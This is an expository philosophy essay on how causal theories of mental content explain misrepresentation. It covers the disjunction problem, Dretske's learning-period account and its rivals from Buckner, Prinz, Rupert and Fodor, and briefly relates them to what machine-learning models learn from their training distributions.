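# Learning as what fixes meaning: misrepresentation, learning periods and the training distribution

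## The problem: how an inner state can be wrong about the world

Causal theories of mental content are attempts to explain what makes a thought be about one thing and not another. They start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the early versions from the late 1970s on. Error has been the hard part for all of these theories, because if a thought is about whatever causes it, it is hard to see how anyone could think something false. Dretske proposed in 1981 that a mental state gets its meaning from what caused it while the thinker was learning, so later misapplications are mistakes. AI models also get their inner states by learning from examples, so the proposal and the objections to it are now relevant to them too.

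A small child who has learned the word "bird" from sparrows, pigeons and ducks points at a passing airplane and says "bird". This is a mistake, but it is harder to say what makes it one. Part of the answer is that English speakers use "bird" for birds and not for airplanes. But thoughts don't seem to get their meaning from conventions as words do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, people could think about percentages before any society agreed on the sign "%", and infants and many animals seem to represent the world without a language. If the child really thought that a bird was passing, the thought was wrong before the child spoke.

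A *state* is an inner condition of a mind or machine that may stand for something, such as the firing of a particular group of neurons. An *occurrence* is one instance of a state (philosophers usually say "tokening"). The *content* of a state is what it represents, and it determines whether an occurrence is correct. If the state behind the child's word has the content "bird", an occurrence is correct when a bird is there and incorrect when an airplane is there instead. An incorrect occurrence is a *misrepresentation*.

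So the child has misrepresented the airplane only if the state has the content "bird". If its content is "winged thing in the sky", the child was right and merely used an English word that doesn't quite match the thought. We can't tell from the episode alone which content the state has, so a theory of content has to explain what determines it.

### Meaning that cannot be false

Smoke means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean that the tree had a certain age. Philosophers call this *natural meaning*, following Paul Grice, who distinguished it from other kinds of meaning in 1948. It depends on one thing reliably going with another, and it can't be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, even if people who saw it thought so. Beliefs and sentences, however, keep their meaning when they are false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a girl's spots mean that she has measles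 only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing even when Colleen is well.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, built his theory of mind on information, a notion very close to natural meaning. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of gas in the tank is 1. By this definition, a gauge stuck at "full" carries no information about the tank's being full, rather than false information. Dretske accepted this, comparing false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But he also held that beliefs must be able to misrepresent how things stand, so he had to explain how beliefs that can be false could arise from information that cannot.

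Causal theories try to understand belief by starting from things like smoke and fuel gauges because most people who work on these theories accept the *naturalistic constraint*, which says that the account may not use meaning or intention to explain meaning. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) wrote that we want a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers", "true", "believes" or "intends". He worried that meaning might otherwise have no place in the natural order that the sciences describe.

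The constraint rules out some answers. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect the speaker intends it to have on an audience. That may be a good account of speech, but it takes for granted the content of the speaker's intention, which is part of what a causal theory has to explain. Similarly, it is true that the child made a mistake because the child was thinking of a bird, but the theory has to explain what makes the child's thought about a bird.

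Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be. Robert Cummins argued in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, that avoiding the forbidden words is easy. Suppose we want to say, without mentioning meaning, when a cat is sure to trigger someone's "cat" state. We can find one occasion on which a cat did trigger it, name whatever mechanism was at work, and say that a cat would trigger the state whenever that mechanism operated on it in similar circumstances. This avoids the forbidden words but teaches us nothing about representation. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, would relax the constraint. Geologists did well with the notion of a tectonic plate, and biologists with the notion of a species, without reducing either to physics, so he asks only that an account of content not rest in the end on unexplained facts about content. I think the looser version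 is more reasonable, but the choice matters little here because a circular answer fails both versions.

### Dogs and foxes

Causation looks like a promising candidate for Fodor's condition C. The older idea, that thoughts represent what they resemble, as pictures seem to do, has two well-known defects. First, resemblance runs both ways, so a sitter resembles her portrait even though she does not represent it. Second, resemblance cannot single out an individual. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, and it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Causation avoids both problems, and it is clearly a natural relation.

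The simplest causal account of representation is what Fodor later named the *crude causal theory*. In this theory, each occurrence of a state stands for the thing that caused it, and the state in general represents the property whose instances reliably cause it. If dogs reliably cause a certain state in me, that state represents dogs.

The first problem arises on a theory where each particular belief is true if the condition that caused it holds. Only what exists can cause anything, so that condition must hold, and the theory can assign truth conditions only to true beliefs. Fodor noted that Plato had faced the same difficulty in explaining how false belief is possible.

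The theory does not permit an obvious and plausible repair, which is to let the general pattern fix a state's content and judge single occurrences against it. On this proposal, my state means "dog" because dogs usually cause it. If a fox at the far end of a field causes it one evening, that occurrence still means "dog", so I have misrepresented the fox.

1. A state represents whatever condition its occurrences best correlate with.
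2. Dogs cause occurrences of my state.
3. Foxes in poor light also cause occurrences of my state.
4. So the occurrences correlate better with "dog, or fox in poor light" than with "dog" alone.
5. So, by the first step, the state represents "dog, or fox in poor light".
6. The thing in the field was a fox in poor light, so the occurrence was correct.

This is the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement joined by "or"). It arises for any supposed mistake, because we can always include whatever caused the mistake in the state's content, and then the state is no longer mistaken.

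Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that we can make any cause reliable by describing the case in enough detail. This is his reply to the objection that foxes are not a *reliable* cause of the state, since most foxes don't trigger it. Suppose I meet 100 animals, of which 10 are dogs, 10 are foxes and 80 are something else. The state occurs for 9 of the dogs and for 2 of the foxes. I saw those two foxes at dusk and the other eight in daylight. For each candidate content, we can count the animals on which the state and the content disagree. For "dog" there are 3, the dog I missed and the two foxes that triggered the state. For "dog or fox" there are 9, the missed dog and the eight daylight foxes. For "dog, or fox at dusk" there is only the missed dog. If that dog was standing behind a hedge, we can change the content again to exclude dogs behind hedges, and then I have made no errors.

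Appealing to reliability also doesn't account for mistakes that people make regularly. In Cummins's example, someone always takes shrews for mice. Shrews are then a perfectly reliable cause of that person's "mouse" state, so the crude causal theory can't explain why the habit is a mistake.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Fodor called a sort of "principle of charity" built into causal theories and thought Dretske accepted. A weaker premise would allow some error. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) consider a theory on which a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated, and they point out that this obviously makes misrepresentation possible. In my example the state occurs for 90% of dogs and only 11% of animals overall, so it is positively correlated with dogs,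 and its occurrences for the two dusk foxes are errors. But the state is also positively correlated with "dog or fox" (55%) and with "dog, or fox at dusk" (about 92%). The weaker premise therefore allows error but doesn't determine which content the state must match to be correct. Sober and colleagues appeal to natural selection to determine this, and identify circumstances in which it would favor a belief with the narrower content.

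Foxes are only one sort of unwanted cause that a causal theory has to exclude from the content of a "dog" state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several others. A dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode might trigger the state. So might the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", though in that case the thinker hasn't made a mistake. The theory also has to exclude the links in the causal chain between the dog and the brain. Whenever I see a dog, it casts a pattern on my retina that triggers the state, so the theory must explain why the state represents dogs and not retinal patterns.

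The rival content doesn't have to contain an "or". Frogs snap at any small moving black spot, so one can ask whether the frog's state represents flies or moving black spots. Greenberg uses horses to show that the puzzle also arises when a state fails to occur. If some horses look so much like cows that they never trigger my "horse" state, a critic can say that the state represents only horses that look like horses, and that I was never wrong about the others.

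Fodor still thought that some kind of causal theory was the best hope for making scientific sense of belief, but he wanted a principled way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger it. Dretske's way was to count only the causes at work during learning. Fodor's own answer, a few years later, was that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, and not the other way round.

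Saul Kripke had raised a closely related puzzle in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on the subject. A woman who has only ever added smaller numbers works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. Kripke asks what makes it the case that she meant addition by "plus" all along, and not "quaddition", a function that matches addition until one of the numbers reaches 57 and gives 5 from then on. Her past sums fit both. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to answer 115, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant, 115 would be the right answer to her question and she could never get a sum wrong. We can't work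 out which of her answers are right from her dispositions alone, just as we can't work out which things my "dog" state correctly applies to from the full list of things that trigger it. Greenberg takes the two puzzles to be versions of a single question, and he adds that Kripke's doesn't need a new or unusually large sum. If a person has always made the same apparent slip, we can still ask whether it is a slip or the correct use of a different concept.

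Machine-learning models raise this question too, and we can inspect the examples they learned from. *Training* is the process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that its output on a large set of examples comes closer to a target. A language model trains on text cut into short units called tokens (unrelated to the philosophers' tokenings), and its usual target is the next token. The *training distribution* is the range of those examples and how often each kind appears, and *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. The model's states are its activations, the patterns of numbers that an input produces inside it. Suppose an image model trained on thousands of daytime photographs of dogs and none of foxes, and now runs on a night camera at the edge of a wood. A fox walks past and produces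 the activation that dogs produced during training. Whether the model has misrepresented the fox depends on the content of that activation, and a list of everything that triggers it is not enough to decide this.

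## Dretske's account: meaning fixed during learning

The idea of counting only the causes at work during learning comes from Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which treats meaning as a kind of information-carrying role. On this view, the child's state means "bird" because learning gave it the function of carrying the information that a bird is there. Error is possible because the state can sometimes fail to perform that function.

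### What it takes to carry information

Dretske's full definition of information adds the receiver's prior knowledge to the condition that the fuel gauge had to meet. Call the signal r, the thing it is about s, and what the receiver already knows k. Then r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, and less than 1 given k alone. The second half of the condition excludes anything the receiver already knew. Including k also explains why the same signal can carry different information for two people. If you know that your opponent's knight must be on one of two squares, you can conclude that it is on the second when you learn that it isn't on the first. Someone without that knowledge learns only that it isn't on the first.

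The probability also has to rest on a law, not coincidence. A thermometer in my room that reads 72°F carries information about my room because it wouldn't read 72°F unless the room were at that temperature. It carries no information about your room, even if your room is also at 72°F.

On Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes the probability of that 1. This is a strict requirement, since most of us would say that a gauge that is right 95% of the time carries information. One of his three reasons for it concerns combined claims. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal could then make it 0.91 likely that an animal is a bird and 0.91 likely that it is female, but only about 0.83 likely that it is both, if the two are independent. The signal would carry the information that the animal is a bird and that it is female, but not that it is a female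 bird.

His second reason is what he calls the *xerox principle*, that information should be preserved along a chain. If a sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries the information that someone is pressing the button. A probability threshold of 0.9 would break this principle, because two links with a probability of 0.91 each can give a chain of only about 0.83. The sound could then fail to carry the information that someone is pressing the button, even though each link meets the threshold.

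The last reason is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that it is red just from knowing what is in the bag. You also can't know before a fair lottery with a million tickets that yours will lose, although it almost certainly will.

Dretske argues that we always measure information against conditions that we treat as fixed. This is his reply to the objection that no signal ever carries information, because nothing in the real world has a probability of 1. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but engineers don't count that possibility when they work out what the needle indicates. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. Dretske admits that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

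Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary printed with Dretske's précis, that this deals with malfunction but not with ordinary error. He pointed out that since the 18th century the theory of measurement has recognized errors that have no identifiable source and persist whatever we do. If Suppes is right about measurement, as he seems to be, the probability of 1 is an idealization, and we have to see whether it harms an account of meaning.

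### One piece of information and not the rest

A signal that carries one piece of information also carries many others. If it carries the information that a figure is a square, it also carries the information that the figure is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram and that it is not a circle. Dretske describes these other pieces as *nested* in the first. By contrast, when Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, though his saying them may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he can speak English. If meaning comes from information, something has to single out one piece as the meaning.

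Dretske (1981) does this in *Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of the same book, by distinguishing two ways of carrying information. A signal carries the information that s is F in *digital form* if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in *analog form*. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because the photograph also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

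Dretske describes a device that converts information from analog to digital form. A speedometer registers speeds from 0 to 99 miles per hour and feeds them to a box that can sound four tones, so that a new driver knows when to shift gears. The lowest tone covers 0 to 14, the next 15 to 24, the next 25 to 49 and the highest 50 to 99. At 43 miles per hour the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits of information (each bit halves the number of possibilities). The tone for 25 to 49 carries only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possible speeds to 25. The box sounds the same tone at 32 and 43. Dretske thinks any system classifies things by ignoring differences like this, so a device that passed on everything it received wouldn't have recognized anything.

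Unlike the box, which can't change its ranges, a child can learn. A girl learning to recognize daffodils may have better eyes than her nearsighted teacher, so she may already be getting more information from the flowers than the teacher does. But she lacks the ability to extract the information that they are daffodils and ignore the rest. On this account, learning a concept is a more or less permanent change in that ability.

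### The learning situation

This doesn't yet make error possible, since information can't be false. Dretske uses maps to explain how something can mean what isn't so. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is. It means this because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts the ink in the wrong place, that patch carries no information about water. But it still belongs to a type of mark that has this job, so it still means that there is water there, and the map is wrong.

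Dretske proposes that the states in a child's brain get their functions from learning, not from convention. A child who calls an airplane a bird illustrates the proposal.

1. Adults show the child birds and things that aren't birds, and give feedback on the child's responses.
2. They make sure that the child gets a good look, so that the signals really do carry the information that something is a bird. In a passage from the 1981 book that Fodor quotes, Dretske stresses the "special care" that goes into this.
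3. The child develops a state that responds selectively to this information, and can now tell birds from other animals.
4. An airplane passes and triggers the state, although the signal doesn't carry the information that something is a bird.
5. The state developed to carry that information, so this occurrence also represents the airplane as a bird, and it is false.

The second step matters because a child who learned "bird" at dusk would be getting signals that could come from birds or bats. Those signals couldn't produce a state with the job of carrying the information that something is a bird. Dretske writes that how the child manages the third step is, as far as he is concerned, "a miracle". He explains what the state means once learning has succeeded and leaves open how learning succeeds.

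Dretske (1983), in *The epistemology of belief*, argues that a system can't represent anything as Q unless it can process the information that something is Q. It follows, at least for simple concepts that we learn from examples, that any creature able to believe that something is a bird, even falsely, is the kind of creature that could know that something is a bird.

### Water and oxygen

The examples a child learns from always have more than one thing in common. By natural law, every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so every signal that carried the information that water was present also carried the information that oxygen was present. Dretske asks why the child's state doesn't mean that oxygen is present.

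His answer depends on what it means for information to cause something. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce their arrival with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived, but the loudness and pitch don't. If the pattern leads you to believe that your friend is at the door, the information causes your belief. The same knocks may scare away a fly, but the information doesn't cause that, because any knocks of about that loudness would do the same.

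The meaning of the child's state likewise depends on which properties of the signals produce the response. We can test this by showing the child things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust or air. If the child doesn't respond to them as water, the child has not become sensitive to oxygen, even though oxygen was there in every lesson. The child's concept may at first only roughly match the adult concept of water, but Dretske expects it to get closer with time.

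This check works because oxygen occurs without water. Every sample of water is a sample of H2O, and vice versa, so no sample could show which of the two the child is sensitive to. In his 1981 book, Dretske distinguishes the two concepts by their parts. Thinking of something as H2O requires a concept of hydrogen, but a child can think of water without one.

The check also relies on how the child responds to things that were not in the lessons. Fodor argued against Dretske in a similar way, asking what would have happened if an airplane had appeared in the lessons.

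### Counting birds and airplanes

Suppose the child's state occurs 40 times during learning, each time because of a bird. It then occurs 50 more times, 45 because of a bird and 5 because of an airplane. We can treat these shares as the probabilities in the definition, provided lawful connections underlie them.

| Occurrences that fix content | Birds | Airplanes | Probability of a bird, given the state | Content | Errors after learning |
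|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 during learning | 40 | 0 | 1 | "bird" | 5 |
| All 90 | 85 | 5 | about 0.94 | "bird or airplane" | 0 |

If we count only the occurrences during learning, the state has the content "bird", and the child is wrong 5 times out of 50 afterwards. If we count all 90, the state doesn't carry the information that a bird is there, because the share caused by birds is 0.94, which is less than 1. It does carry the information that a bird or an airplane is there, so every occurrence is correct and the disjunction problem returns. If only learning counts, the content would still be "bird" even if airplanes triggered 45 of the 50 later occurrences, and the child would be wrong 45 times.

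The requirement of digital form explains why the content isn't broader or narrower than "bird". Suppose the 40 birds were 15 sparrows, 15 pigeons and 10 ducks. The probability of a sparrow, given the state, is 15/40, so the state doesn't carry the information that a sparrow is there. The probability of an animal is 1, but being an animal is nested in being a bird. The counts can't exclude "sparrow, pigeon or duck", which also has a probability of 1 and is more specific than "bird". Dretske would have to answer, as he did about oxygen, that the child has become sensitive to features that robins have too, and would recognize a robin as a bird.

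The count also shows why someone who requires a probability of 1 needs a learning period. If 0.9 were enough, 85 birds out of 90 would meet the requirement. The state could then carry the information that a bird was there without any learning period, and the 5 airplanes would be errors. Dretske's three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rule out this solution, so he locates error in the time after learning.

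But the same strictness makes the account fragile during learning. If an airplane had triggered just one of the 40 occurrences, the probability of a bird would have been 39/40, or 0.975. The content would then have been "bird or airplane", and the child would never again be wrong about an airplane. Children do misuse words while learning them, but the count above leaves this out, as does Fodor's version of the case, which assumes learning without errors. Suppes's point somewhat weakens the account here, because a little random error makes a voltmeter's reading only slightly less precise, whereas a single stray occurrence would change what the state means. Dretske can reply that early slips don't count, because content depends on what the state responds to once the child can reliably tell birds from other things. That seems reasonable, but he then needs a way to say when the child has reached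 that point.

### What the account gains

If we grant the cut between the learning period and what follows, the account explains something the crude causal theory couldn't, which is how the child's thought can mean bird when an airplane caused it. The birds in the lessons had already fixed what thoughts of that type mean. The account uses probabilities, laws and the order of events, and doesn't assume that anything already has a meaning. The possible exception is the teacher, who presumably intends the child to learn about birds.

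Dretske's account also explains why Cummins's person who always takes shrews for mice is making a mistake. If the person learned from mice, the state still means "mouse", however regularly shrews cause it. Dretske has a similar example of a gullible man who will believe there are three elephants in your backyard if you tell him so. His beliefs about elephants are a poor guide to where the elephants are, but on this account they are still about elephants, and when he sees some in your backyard himself, he knows they are there.

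It isn't clear that the account covers states that nobody learned. Dretske allows that we may be born with some concepts, but Fodor objected that if errors are departures from what was learned, inborn information could never be false. Fodor's main objections were to the line Dretske draws between the learning period and what follows it. He denied that learning stops at a particular moment, and he argued that an airplane shown to the child before that moment would have triggered the state too. Dretske later revised the account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

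## Other accounts of which causes fix content

On Dretske's 1981 account, a single airplane during the lessons would have changed what the child's state means. Learners often make mistakes, so several philosophers, including Dretske, have looked for a different way to pick out the causes that fix content. To compare their answers, suppose a girl named Nora has come across dogs on 100 occasions and foxes on 20. A certain brain state occurred on 90 of the occasions with dogs and on the 3 when she saw a fox at dusk, but never for the 17 foxes she saw in daylight. If these encounters were her lessons, the 1981 account gives the state the content "dog or fox", because dogs caused only 90 of its 93 occurrences, and it implies that Nora was never wrong. It seems natural, though, to say that the state means "dog" and that she was wrong about three foxes.

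### What a state is good for

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske considered what a state leads to as well as what causes it. On this account, as Rupert (2018) explains in *Representation and mental representation*, to *indicate* that something is so is just to carry the information that it is so, which means a state cannot indicate something false. Nora's state indicates only that there is a dog or a fox.

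Error becomes possible through reinforcement, the kind of learning in which success strengthens the behavior that led to it.

1. Nora's state occurs when she sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a fox.
2. On some of these occasions the state causes her to hold out her hand.
3. Dogs come and lick the hand. Nora likes this, and the link between the state and the gesture gets stronger.
4. Foxes run away, which does nothing to strengthen the link.
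5. In time the state reliably makes her hold out her hand, and it does so because dogs were there when the gesture worked.
6. The state now has the function of indicating dogs, so when a fox triggers it, it misrepresents the fox.

This improves on the 1981 account because the three foxes can turn up during learning without changing the result, so Dretske no longer needs a learning period free of errors.

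The account also explains how the meaning of a state can make a difference to what someone does. An opera singer's voice may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words has nothing to do with the shattering. Similarly, it looks as if only the physical properties of Nora's state could move her hand. Dretske accepts this for any particular movement, where he calls the state the *triggering cause*. But explaining why this state leads Nora to hold out her hand and not to climb a tree requires mentioning dogs. Dretske calls what explains this link a *structuring cause*. In Rupert's example, someone has a state that cows trigger and that horses sometimes trigger by mistake. It comes to make the person fetch a milking stool and not a saddle, because fetching the stool worked out when a cow was there.

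Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that machine-learning systems that learn from rewards and those that learn from correct answers both meet Dretske's criteria for being an agent, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. He thinks the criteria are too generous, and that of the two kinds, only systems that learn from rewards are agents.

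The main difficulty is that reinforcement responds to whatever correlates with the reward, and usually many things do. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a bird that has learned to snap at flies. The state that controls the snapping correlated, to different degrees, with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which also correlated with getting fed. Nora's case has the same problem. Friendly dogs licked her hand and unfriendly ones presumably didn't, so perhaps her state has the function of indicating friendly dogs. But every friendly dog was also a furry animal that came when she held out her hand, so the state might instead have the function of indicating furry animals that do this.

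Buckner thinks Dretske faces a dilemma. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, it is fairly clear what a state indicates, but real learning never provides one. If a weaker correlation is enough, the account fits real learning, but a state then indicates too many things. Buckner reads Dretske's later work as moving to the weaker notion, while Rupert reads Dretske as keeping the strict one and relying on reinforcement to select part of what the state indicates. On both readings, reinforcement has to select from what the state indicates, so the bird remains a problem. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) is also negative, concluding that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although the way it fails points toward a better theory.

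### Where the mistakes lead

Buckner's own theory replaces reinforcement with learning from prediction errors. A creature that learns this way constantly predicts what it will perceive next, compares the prediction with what it then perceives, and adjusts its states when the two differ. His main example is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a neural network that has to predict its next input from its current one. It has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it can't memorize everything. The errors make the network represent two input patterns differently when they lead to different outcomes, and the shortage of units makes it represent them similarly when they lead to the same outcomes.

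On this theory, the content of a state is whatever property the creature's error correction would make the state better at indicating in its environment, if the state changes at all. Suppose Nora sees a fox at dusk and her state occurs. She expects barking and a wagging tail, but the animal slips silently into a hedge. If this keeps happening, she will come to rely more on the narrow muzzle and thick tail, and her state will respond to foxes less and less. Because learning would make the state a better indicator of dogs, it already means "dog", and she was wrong about the fox.

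Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo for the first time and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so it would be hard to explain why she was wrong using only her abilities up to then. Buckner says she was wrong because she would learn to tell the two apart once she found out about her mistake. On his account, a state can have content before learning is finished, even if learning never finishes.

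The theory may look circular, since we seem to need to know what a state means before we can count an error against it. Buckner replies that the creature never compares a state with that state's meaning. A bird-watcher fooled by a plastic duck expects quacking and feathers, and notices that something is wrong when the duck doesn't quack. Noticing this takes only simpler states, which respond to sounds and shapes and have their own simpler kind of content. For the same reason, he excludes learning in which somebody outside supplies the right answer, because that person would then be detecting the error, which the theory is supposed to explain.

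Frogs that never learn to stop snapping at pellets don't have a state that means "fly" on this theory, since nothing is moving their state toward flies. Buckner sums this up as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". The result is sensible for frogs, but it causes a problem in Nora's case. If she lived where dogs and foxes were only ever distant shapes on a hillside, the difference between them would never make her predictions fail, and her state would mean "dog or fox". Her content depends on evidence she would get later from her surroundings, even if she dies tomorrow. Her state could also be heading toward more than one group of animals. The members of each group, whether spaniels, dogs or mammals, have stable features in common, so the theory has to specify the level at which learning will settle. Buckner would answer that the need to predict well with few resources decides this.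 That may be right, but it makes the content of a state depend on how much detail is useful to its owner.

### The first cause

In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz shrinks the learning period to a single occasion. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, gives the two conditions that a concept has to meet in order to refer to a kind of thing:

1. A member of that kind was the concept's *incipient cause*, which means that it caused the concept to form in the first place.
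2. Members of that kind cause the concept to occur in all nearby possible worlds in which the thinker has the concept. A possible world is a way things could have been, and it is nearby if it differs only slightly from how things are.

Suppose Nora's state formed when the neighbor's spaniel walked up to her stroller. Dogs meet the first condition. They also meet the second, because they would still trigger the state if they were slightly taller or Nora's eyesight were slightly worse. Foxes fail the first condition, however many she later mistakes for dogs. The account therefore allows for errors from the state's second occurrence onward, and Prinz never has to say when learning ends.

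The first condition is almost solely responsible for excluding foxes from the content. Covariation alone would include them, because foxes at dusk would also fool Nora in nearby worlds. The first condition also excludes look-alikes she has never met. If some other clear liquid had filled the lakes, it would have triggered her "water" state, but her state didn't form because of that liquid.

The main difficulty is that so much depends on one event. Artiga adapts a case that Prinz himself discusses. An alligator causes John to form a concept, and by chance John never sees an alligator again. He applies the concept to crocodiles for the rest of his life and becomes an expert on them. If the concept can only refer to what first caused it, John has been mistaking crocodiles for alligators the whole time. Similarly, if a fox had walked past Nora's stroller at dusk, a minute before the spaniel,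 her state would mean "fox", and she would have been wrong about all 90 dogs.

Prinz has two replies. The first is that John forms a new concept at some point, which a crocodile does cause. Artiga objects that the new concept would then have to appear at a particular crocodile, perhaps the 56th, so that John was wrong about the 55th and right about the next. Prinz's second reply is to accept the result and compare concepts to tools. Something made to swat flies remains a fly swatter even if you only ever use it as a paperweight. But it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it to be one, and an account of content can't take intentions for granted. Artiga adds that a fly swatter can also be a paperweight, whereas on Prinz's account John's concept can't also be about crocodiles.

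The first cause also belongs to many kinds. The spaniel was a dog, a mammal and an animal, and all of these meet both conditions. Prinz tries to narrow this down by asking whether dogs would still trigger the state if they looked different. If so, it is a concept of a kind of thing, and if not, it is a concept of a look. This doesn't decide between dogs and mammals, since both are kinds.

Artiga tries to improve the test on Prinz's behalf. Where two properties both meet the conditions, we look at the nearest possible worlds in which something has one property without the other, and see which property still triggers the state. To find out whether Nora's state means "dog" or "thing that looks like a dog", we consider worlds in which some things look like dogs and aren't. But some of these lookalikes would trigger her state even if it did mean "dog", because she can make mistakes in those worlds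 too, so the disjunction problem returns.

### The most efficient cause

In 1999, Robert Rupert proposed the *best test theory*, on which a mental state refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Natural kinds are groupings that exist in nature, such as species or chemical substances. A kind's efficiency is the share of encounters with its members in which the state occurs. The theory counts encounters over the thinker's whole life and doesn't separate learning from what comes after.

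Nora's state occurred in response to 90 of 100 dogs (0.90) and 3 of 20 foxes (0.15). On Rupert's account, the state therefore refers to dogs, and the three responses to foxes were mistakes. Rupert uses the probability of the state given a dog, whereas Dretske used the probability of a dog given the state.

The difference matters if one kind of animal is much more common than another. Suppose Nora grows up beside a wood and meets 2,000 foxes, of which 300 trigger the state. Foxes now account for 300 of its 390 occurrences, and the probability of a dog, given the state, falls to about 0.23. But the efficiency of foxes is still 0.15, so the state still refers to dogs. The account's greatest strength is that someone can misapply a concept most of the time and still have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one kind causes a state on 4 of 6 encounters,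 a second on 3 of 3 and a third on 1 of 4. The state refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often.

The theory needs the restriction to natural kinds. If we allowed "dog, or fox at dusk" as a candidate, its efficiency in the original example would be 93 out of 103, or about 0.903, which is just above the 0.90 for dogs, and Nora would have been right about the foxes. The theory can exclude this candidate because no natural kind consists of dogs and dusk foxes. But the restriction means the theory covers only terms for natural kinds, so we need another account of how people think about chairs or birthdays.

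A high share can also come from very few encounters. Suppose Nora has seen only one coyote, at dusk, and it triggered her state. The efficiency of coyotes is then 1 out of 1, which is higher than 0.90, so her "dog" state refers to coyotes. A defender could require a minimum number of encounters before a kind counts, but then there would have to be a first coyote that counts, and Artiga's complaint about the 56th crocodile applies here too.

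The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different worry. A small child may be much more familiar with the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than with any pig. If sentences are a natural kind, the question may be the most efficient cause of the child's "pig" state, which would then refer to a question. Electrodes and drugs, which could also cause the state, are less of a problem because the theory counts only what has actually happened to a thinker, and most people never have an electrode in their brain.

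### Foxes because of dogs

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, uses no history at all. He held that foxes trigger Nora's state only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it whatever foxes did. He called this *asymmetric dependence*. A state means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
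3. the dependence holds at a single time, and isn't about which connection came first.

We can test this by imagining that we break one link at a time. If Nora lost her ability to recognize dogs, foxes at dusk would stop triggering her state too, because they trigger it only by passing for dogs. If instead she learned to recognize foxes in any light, dogs would still trigger it. So the fox link depends on the dog link, but not the other way round. How often each animal triggers the state doesn't matter. Even if foxes triggered it on 19 encounters out of 20, it would still mean "dog" as long as they did so by passing for dogs.

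The theory treats the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" in the same way, since it makes Nora think of dogs only because her state is already connected with dogs. Under the third condition, the state could still mean "dog" even if someone came to recognize dogs by first watching foxes, because what matters is which link depends on which now. The condition also excludes the case of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell because they had earlier salivated at food. That dependence is on the past, so the theory doesn't imply that saliva means "food".

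An electrode in the right place would still trigger Nora's state even if dogs had never existed. We could presumably do this to any brain state, so few states would meet the second condition. The account also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people long took for a single one, jade. If either stopped triggering a person's "jade" state, so would the other, because they seemed exactly alike. Each link depends on the other, so the state can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that it can't mean "jade" either, since breaking the link with one of the minerals would also break the link with jade.

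A similar problem arises from how Nora perceives dogs. Suppose, for simplicity, that she recognizes every dog by one look. If dogs came to look different, they would stop triggering her state, but the old look would still trigger it, for instance on a fox at dusk. If the look stopped triggering the state, dogs and foxes would stop triggering it too. Dogs and foxes therefore trigger the state only because the look does, and by Fodor's test the state means "dog-look". More realistically, she knows dogs by many looks and sounds, so no single one is fundamental. But dogs aren't fundamental either, because each look or sound could still trigger the state without them.

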